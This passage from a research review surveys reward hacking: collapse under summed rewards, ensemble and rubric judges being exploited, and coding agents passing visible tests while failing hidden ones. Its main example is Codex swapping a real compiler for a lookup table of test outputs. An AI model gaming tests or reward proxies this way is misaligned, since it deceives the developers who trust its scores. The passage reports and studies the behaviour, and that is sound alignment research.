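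A KL penalty could not replace a better rule. A weak penalty (β = 0.01) did not prevent the collapse, and a strong one (β = 1) kept the models from learning much.

### Model size matters, but without a steady trend

In the negative-answer test, the better of two rules for combining rewards differed between the two Qwen models. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model (0.040) but worked on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.616). Taking the smaller reward worked on the 1.7-billion model (0.387) but failed on the 4-billion model (0.051).

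The weighted sum may have worked on the larger model because that model learned to solve problems faster, so fewer groups lacked a correct answer. It did not start out better, as only 4.9% of its attempts were correct before training. When the score is the smaller reward, the model earns credit only on problems whose true answer is negative, so it loses nothing on the rest by always giving a negative answer. The larger model may have solved enough of the negative-answer problems to learn this shortcut, while the smaller one had too little reward to learn from. If both explanations are right, greater ability makes the intended behaviour easier to learn under the weighted sum, but makes the shortcut easier to learn when the score is the smaller reward. Li and colleagues did not test either explanation.

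Runs on other models show no trend either. On Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the equal sum in the negative-answer test reduced pass@4 to about 0.08, from more than 0.9 with correctness alone. These models had easier problems and could already solve over 80% of them in four attempts, but this high starting accuracy did not prevent the drop. Taking the smaller reward instead of the sum gave 0.083 on the 3-billion model and 0.235 on the 8-billion one, so the larger model did better, the opposite of the result on Qwen.

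The largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, got 70.8% of single attempts right when trained on correctness alone. Adding the negative-answer reward reduced this to 4.4%. Adding the brevity reward instead reduced it to 57.9%, a much smaller proportional loss than on the 4-billion-parameter model. But the 30-billion-parameter model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and responses of up to about 500 tokens counted as short, so the smaller loss may be unrelated to model size.

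Its negative-answer run kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the 500 steps and then collapsed. If the team had stopped training earlier, the summed reward would have looked safe. The 4-billion model, which did well with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, might also have collapsed with longer training, since lowering the auxiliary weight on the 1.7-billion model only postponed the collapse. Li and colleagues report one figure for each setting, with no spread across training seeds, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

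These results give some support to the claim that alignment seen at small scale need not persist. A developer who tested the smaller-reward rule only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model would not have foreseen its problems at 4 billion, and one who tested the weighted sum there would have rejected a rule that worked on the larger model. The results don't support the stronger claim that larger models do worse, and apart from the 30-billion runs they come from small models.

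### When the verdict depends on the goal

Rewarding negative answers is artificial, and Li and colleagues chose all their auxiliary rewards to test a theory. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary combination in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length budget. By step 40, the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Accuracy had fallen from 0.258 at step 35 to 0.090, but the other two rewards together had risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, which raised the total reward from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3.

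During training, the team's remedy raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving, and lowers the weight of rewards that are already high and stable. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
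| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights made the model much less accurate than it had been before, while training with changing weights made it slightly more accurate. But changing weights gave worse results than equal weights on format, length and the average of all three measures, which the equal-weight run was trained to maximise. If the designers valued the three measures equally, the equal-weight run was a success and the remedy of changing the weights made the result worse. If format and length count equally, the remedy scores higher overall only if accuracy makes up more than about 51% of the total.

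Most designers would say that accuracy is worth far more than that, in which case their weights misstated what they wanted. Yuan and colleagues also tried giving accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards. With fixed weights, accuracy reached only 45.9, still below its level before training. With weights that kept this preference but adapted during training, it reached 60.2. Better fixed weights solved only part of the problem. The rest arose during training, because once nearly every response in a group is short and wrong, GRPO has few correct answers to reinforce.

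By contrast, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 8.5 to 15.9 with the same equal weights. This model was much worse at mathematics to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

### Constraints and normalisation

Developers can combine rewards without choosing weights by hand. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, set a target for each reward and trained the policy to reach the targets without overshooting them. They used GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of text quality as the true reward.

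When the team trained on either reward alone, the true reward rose to a turning point, which they call a proxy point, and then fell. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of targets for training on both differed from the two separate proxy points and worked better.

The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its target. During training, the algorithm raises a reward's weight (a Lagrange multiplier) when the reward is below target and lowers it, below zero if necessary, when the reward is above target. This version beat ordinary training with fixed weights and remained more stable when the team trained three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding good targets requires some access to the true reward, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

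Li and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method, which maximised correctness plus a changing weight times the auxiliary reward, and required at least half the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. Once more than half did, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the policy then trained on correctness alone. In the brevity test on the 4-billion-parameter model, it still ended with a pass@4 of 0.222, and all its responses were short. Training on correctness alone did not undo the effect of the auxiliary reward, probably because the policy had almost stopped writing worked solutions by then and so had almost none to reinforce.

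This was a partial test of constrained training. The version that Moskovitz and colleagues found best would have discouraged short responses once there were too many, whereas Li and colleagues set only a minimum. Li and colleagues' method does follow a common design, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes as maximising one main reward while setting minimum thresholds for the others. It had some success in the brevity test on the two Llama models, where it kept single-attempt accuracy above 0.6, about as good as making brevity credit depend on correctness. Correctness-only training reached 0.766.

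Normalisation addresses a different problem. When rewards are added together, one with a wide spread of scores can dominate the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage under ordinary GRPO is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the one with the narrower spread has very little influence on training. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

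One experiment compared ordinary GRPO with a version that standardises each reward separately. The task was translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. When each reward was standardised separately, the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time.

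In the tests by Li and colleagues, the same method failed almost completely, probably because it corrects for differences in spread but not in difficulty. In translation, readability had won because its scores varied more, and standardising removed that effect. But when a group of eight contains one short response and no correct ones, every correctness score is zero, while the short response has a brevity score of √7, or about 2.65, as before. When one response is correct and another is short, both have an advantage of about 2.27.

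Yuan and colleagues found an intermediate result with GDPO, a related method that also normalises each reward separately. With equal weights, average accuracy was 52.5, compared with 37.5 under GRPO and 55.9 before training. PPO reached 54.3 with no special treatment of the rewards, but it also improved formatting much less, so it may have optimised the sum less strongly.

### Giving one reward priority

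Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a search agent and independently arrived at the same remedy as Li and colleagues. The agent's reward was the sum of a correctness score, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and three penalties, for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Early in training, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses running to the length limit, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the limit.

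Verma then multiplied the four behavioural terms by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises smoothly to 0.73 for a perfect one. According to Verma, this stopped the hacking. The account covers one person's training runs, but its auxiliary rewards are ones a developer actually wanted.

Multiplying by correctness has a drawback when the answer is completely wrong, because it also removes Verma's three behavioural penalties. An agent that fails after ten searches then earns the same reward as one that fails after a single search.

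The same difficulty is more serious when the second reward concerns safety. Suppose that completing the user's request is the main reward and avoiding harm is the auxiliary one, combined by the formula of Li and colleagues with λ = 1. Harmful compliance earns 0.5 and a refusal earns 0. If the developer makes avoiding harm the main reward instead, the two scores swap. The formula protects only the main reward, so it does not help when both aims deserve protection, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

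They do propose a way to choose the main reward automatically. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picks the reward that moved the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards responses it would almost never have written before. In every mathematics and programming setting they report, this method picked correctness, and the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. The method assumes that at least one reward has no easy shortcut, and the reward it picks may not be the one the designers care about most.

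Gating the reward on correctness did not fully prevent the shortcut. In the brevity test, 37% to 39% of responses from the gated models were short and wrong, compared with 7% to 8% after training on correctness alone. These responses received no reward, so the habit of writing briefly had apparently spread from problems where it was rewarded to problems where it was not. Changing λ made little difference. Across a sixteenfold range, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

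### When a second reward helps

Adding a reward can also reduce hacking. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the objects and arrangements the prompt asked for. With GenEval as the only reward, the models often drew the right objects but simplified the background or left it out. Adding a second reward, trained on human preferences between pictures, preserved the objects and made the scenes richer. The hacking was less severe and began later, but the shortcuts could still dominate with enough training. Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. They also found that a KL penalty mainly slowed training, and that runs with and without it looked similarly hacked at the same reward.

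This evidence is weaker than the mathematics results because it comes from looking at pictures rather than from a separate measure of the true reward. But it fits the theory of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the danger comes from what a proxy leaves out. The preference reward takes account of the background, which GenEval does not score. A picture can also do well on both rewards, so the policy need not trade one for the other.

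Yuan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained chatbots on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, as scored by one reward model. These three scores tend to rise together. With equal weights, all three improved substantially on both models tested, and changing the weights during training added less than one point out of 100 on average. The same reward model also produced the final scores, so the researchers could not have detected flaws that all three scores share.

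Verma reports the reverse of the usual failure. Training on the correctness score alone collapsed, but training on several rewards did not. A second reward seems to help when it covers something the main reward misses and the policy can earn both together. It does the most damage when it is much easier to earn than the main reward and the policy can collect it without doing the task.

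## Dividing the judgement among several reward models or a checklist

A sum of rewards usually combines different aims, such as correctness and brevity. A developer can also keep one aim and divide the work of judging it. They can train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores, which makes an ensemble, or have a language model mark each response against a list of written criteria. Either way, a response has to pass several checks, so the proxy might be harder to exploit than a single score.

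### Three ways to combine reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three aggregation rules. The simplest is to average the scores. A more cautious rule takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the rules to invented scores from three reward models, with λ at 0.5.

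| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic answer | 4.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.76 |
| Padded answer | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Only model 1 overrates the off-topic answer. Averaging the scores cuts that answer's lead over the helpful one from 2.8 points to 0.2 but doesn't remove it. The helpful answer wins if we take the lowest score or penalise disagreement. But all three models overrate the padded answer, so there is no disagreement to penalise, and the padded answer beats the helpful one under every rule.

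### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxy reward models in the main runs 44 million. The five proxies in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, so the team also trained proxies on data with 25% of the labels wrong.

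In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a typical single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when noise made them inconsistent. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its models prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy.

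In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to do this, which lowered the gold reward considerably. During training on noisy labels, the variance of the five reward models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when training penalised disagreement. Apparently the policy trained on the average was finding responses like the off-topic answer in the table.

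This design overstates the benefit of ensembles, because the gold model that graded the results had also labelled the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. The researchers pretrained T5 models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each of these models five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

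Reward models from the same pretraining run were more alike and tended to overrate the same outputs, so ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n on summaries of Reddit posts, with the largest reward models and simple averaging, the summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so all three may be too high.

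Reinforcement learning pushed the policies further from their starting point, and the larger reward model's scores began to fall in some runs. They fell most often with single reward models, and often with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the members came from different pretraining runs, the scores fell only with members of the smallest size. PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on these preferences, detected more hacking than the larger reward model did.

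Shared errors explain much of the over-optimisation that remained. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length after training for quality, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, as with the padded answer in the table. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once a policy writes responses unlike the training data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

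Five pretraining runs take a lot of compute. Averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models takes less and leaves only one model to run. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that research on weight averaging covers only models that share a pretraining run, which vary less than models pretrained separately. The averaged model also produces only one score, so a developer cannot penalise disagreement between the original models.

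### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors cost. Suppose J judges make errors of equal variance, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Averaging their scores then reduces the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Four judges are worth four if their errors are unrelated, and one if their errors are identical. In a test with reward models from several families, four were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges would ever be worth more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own noise looks exactly like an error that all the others share.

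Shared errors also limit how much a panel helps when its scores are used to pick the best of K responses. If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. This bound leaves out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt. Four judges that are worth only 1.5 independent judges lower the bound by 18% compared with one judge, while four independent judges would halve it.

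Comparing the judges with one another cannot reveal an error they all share. If three judges each give a response a score of 2, it may deserve 2, or it may deserve −1 and all three scores may be too high by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence to tell them apart, such as an answer that someone has checked. Adding more judges with the same bias does not remove it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy converges on the one that the biased average favours.

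In another test by Afrin and Shihab, a model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and five judges chose among them. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the lowest score and the disagreement penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. These differences are within the margin of error. Across all possible choices of judge, however, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points. The two cautious rules, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty, may matter more in a longer search, such as that of Coste and colleagues, who drew up to 12,500 samples.

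Newer methods build uncertainty into training more thoroughly. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) makes uncertainty part of policy optimisation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a range of possible scores and uses that range to derive an adjusted reward. But if the uncertainty estimate comes from an ensemble, neither method can catch a response that every member confidently overrates.

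Other forms of caution can make reward hacking worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models to study policies that had stayed close to their starting point while training on fixed data. Reward hacking was worse when these policies then trained on their own new responses.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by a language model, for one particular prompt. During training, another language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. A program then adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the response meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, and divides the sum by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one undesirable criterion, recommending a wrong dose, with a weight of 4. A response that meets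 the first two criteria and recommends no wrong dose scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14, or about 0.86.

Checklist criteria vary in how easily a policy can exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of its 16 criteria requires the answer to give the peak age as 2 to 3 years, which is useful to the person asking. Another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". A policy could learn to add such phrases and headings without learning any more medicine.

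### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They used a panel of leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only for measurement. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on 92% of both.

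With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

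Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36%, the judge treated a partly met requirement as fully met. In 35%, it treated something unstated as if the response had said it, and in 29% it accepted something only related to the requirement. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. This suggests that different judges' errors overlap. If so, adding a second judge would help less than one might hope.

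Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training score was still rising at that point.

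Ordinary judges have many flaws at once, which makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge so that researchers can reproduce reward hacking and identify when it begins.

### Criteria that leave something out

A rubric can also fail when the judge applies it well. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

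On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall score fell by 1.02, probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. The policy's answers became 2.8 times as long during training, and the number of incorrect claims rose.

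The models judging without a rubric were told to count false claims and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, which probably added to the preference for the original model. The team did not test its explanation by training on rubrics that give errors more weight. Still, the result is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on incomplete proxies.

With both ensembles and rubrics, disagreement between judges warns of exploitation only where the judges make different errors. The panel caught many of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes because it applied the same criteria more carefully. Until the team gave it different instructions, though, it could not catch padding that the criteria did not penalise. Varying what the judges look for may therefore help more than adding judges who all look for the same thing.

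None of these experiments trained a matching policy on a single overall score from the same judge, so they show that a checklist can fail, but not that it fails worse than a single score would.

### Dropping criteria at random

As a simple fix, Yang and colleagues left a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at each training step. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them fairly.

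Suppose two responses are each 4 points ahead of their group's average. The first is 4 points ahead on a single criterion, and the second is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first response and 1 point for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion thus gives a noisier training signal than an answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

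They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to separate test questions. In ordinary training of the 8-billion-parameter model on medicine, the test score from the training judge rose to 72%, while the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The table shows the stronger judge's percentages. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and the last column is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected over those steps.

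| Test and policy size | Peak, all criteria | Late, all criteria | Late, half dropped | Wrongly credited, all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 57.6 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 47.1 |
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 48.3 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 37.3 |

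Dropping half the criteria raised the score late in training in five of the six cases and made no difference in the other. It had little effect on the peaks, so its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better score in every case than continuing to train with half the criteria dropped. But finding the peak takes a stronger judge, and the one used here cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

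Dropout makes the objective less consistent, because the same answer can earn different rewards at different steps. It still helped, presumably because the policy could not predict which criteria would count. But dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late score on medicine of 27.0 compared with 28.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

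Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons, but most used a single run of each method. The 2.8-point gain comes from the only comparison the team ran twice, and in the other pair of runs, dropping criteria individually scored about a point higher.

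### Rewriting faulty criteria

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training begins. A language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France may check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia earns full marks. If a second model confirms the defect, a third rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

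Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing out the bad answers.

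Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training on the unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% after training on the repaired ones. *Rubric Armor* calls this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since a policy gains little on this measure by padding its answers. The method relies on language models to recognise bad answers, so a defect that the judging model cannot detect will remain after the repair.

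### Larger policies

Coste and colleagues kept their policy at 1.4 billion parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues varied the size of the reward models but not of the policy. The rubric experiments provide more evidence on policy size, because Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria at the start, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but exploitation of the judge grew at a similar rate across sizes.

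In the dropout experiments, larger policies had fewer wrongly credited criteria. The fall from the peak to the late average showed no steady trend with policy size. On science, it was 15.9 points for the smallest policy, 21.6 for the middle one and 17.1 for the largest. Both teams compared policies by training steps rather than KL divergence, and nearly every figure comes from a single run. Within these limits, the results agree with the 2022 finding that a larger policy does not exploit a flawed judge more. But both teams varied policy size only with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so it is still unknown whether larger policies exploit gaps in a rubric more when the judge applies it accurately.

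## Coding agents judged by separate tests

A program's test suite is also a checklist, but a computer marks it, so no lenient judge can give credit for a half-met criterion. The suite can still omit requirements. These gaps matter more as coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision) produce more code than anyone can read and developers rely on the tests alone. *SpecBench*, which Bingchen Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI released in May 2026, measures how much passing tests can overstate a program's quality.

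### Visible tests and hidden tests

For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and visible tests that it can run while it works. The visible tests check one feature at a time. Zhao and colleagues then run hidden tests that combine the same features.

One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language. To list the departments where the average salary is above 50,000, for example, the database has to match employees to departments (JOIN), group the rows by department (GROUP BY) and drop the departments with lower averages (HAVING). The visible tests check these operations separately, while a hidden test may combine them all in one query. The specification requires features to work together, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

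The measure is simple:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One database passed every visible test but 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each operation, and the GROUP BY code could not access the columns that JOIN had added.

The reference solutions for the 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. They pass every test, so none of the tasks is impossible. The agents were Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6.

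An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code, using one of three search methods. Linear builds each version on the previous one and returns the last. Autoresearch does the same but returns the version with the highest visible score. AIDE explores several branches and keeps extending the most promising version. The models' parameters did not change, so the optimisation pressure came from search, as in best-of-n, except that later versions could build on earlier ones.

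### Longer programs

Most agents finished with nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so a task's length is a poor predictor of the gap in any particular run.

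Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because the number of possible interactions between features increases faster than the number of features. Ten features need ten single-feature tests, but they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Forty features form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so an agent can get every feature right in isolation and still leave thousands of combinations untested, any of which could fail.

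Of the coding results, this one comes closest to the second step of the argument about fragmented systems, in which parts that work in tested cases are combined in ways nobody has tested. But the failure is in a program, and the result doesn't show whether a model's values or habits would fail in the same way.

The tasks also differed in ways other than length. Tasks under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average, and those over 25,000 lines had 54, although their reference solutions were about nine times as long. Coverage therefore fell from one visible test per 96 lines to one per roughly 840, and a longer program with proportionally more tests might have done better. Most of the short tasks were in Python, while the longest were in C or Go. Each step was limited to ten minutes, or twenty on compiler tasks, and a tree search typically finished within two to four hours. That is little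 time to write an operating system kernel, so some of the larger gaps may come from unfinished work.

### Stronger models

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, had smaller average gaps, although even the strongest had one. MMLU mostly measures general knowledge, and the comparison covers fewer than ten models from different developers. Still, grouping the models by their scores on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, showed a similar pattern. The stronger group wrote more genuine solutions and fewer programs whose features failed to work together.

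When nearly every model passes nearly every visible test, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates almost equals the share of hidden tests failed. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps then means little more than that they write better programs, so it doesn't clearly contradict the traffic simulator result, where larger agents did worse. The gap can also make a bad program look good, because a program that fails every visible and hidden test has a gap of zero. This happened with some of the broken C compilers.

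### More search

Extra search did not reliably close the gap. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three search methods. Codex got its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and increased late in the search. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often grew.

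The clearest case of search doing harm came from the C compiler task. Early in one run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selects by visible score, so it chose the table over the real compiler.

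This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, since the proxy rose by 44 points while the true measure fell from 43% to zero. The gap can also widen without over-optimisation, when both scores rise but the proxy rises faster. A program that goes from passing 60% of visible tests and 50% of hidden tests to passing 95% and 60% is better for its users, even though its gap has grown from 10 points to 35.

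The same caution applies to an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix. Agents tried to speed up pieces of GPU code. They could see how fast each piece ran by itself, while the team privately measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks where the agent improved the public measure but not the private one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of this rise follows from the definition, because a task can count only once the agent has improved the public measure, and more steps give it more chances to do so. The figures show that late public gains are poor evidence of real ones, but they don't show that the code got worse.

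The team also tried having the agent review its own history for signs of hacking. When each step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, the hacking rate on these tasks fell by 17 points. At 10% and 20%, the rate did not fall, so much of the improvement at 15% may be luck.

### Gaming the tests or failing the task

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, features worked alone but failed when combined, or the program mishandled unusual cases. Zhao and colleagues write that the database failure was not deliberate reward hacking, but they still count it in the gap because a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests.

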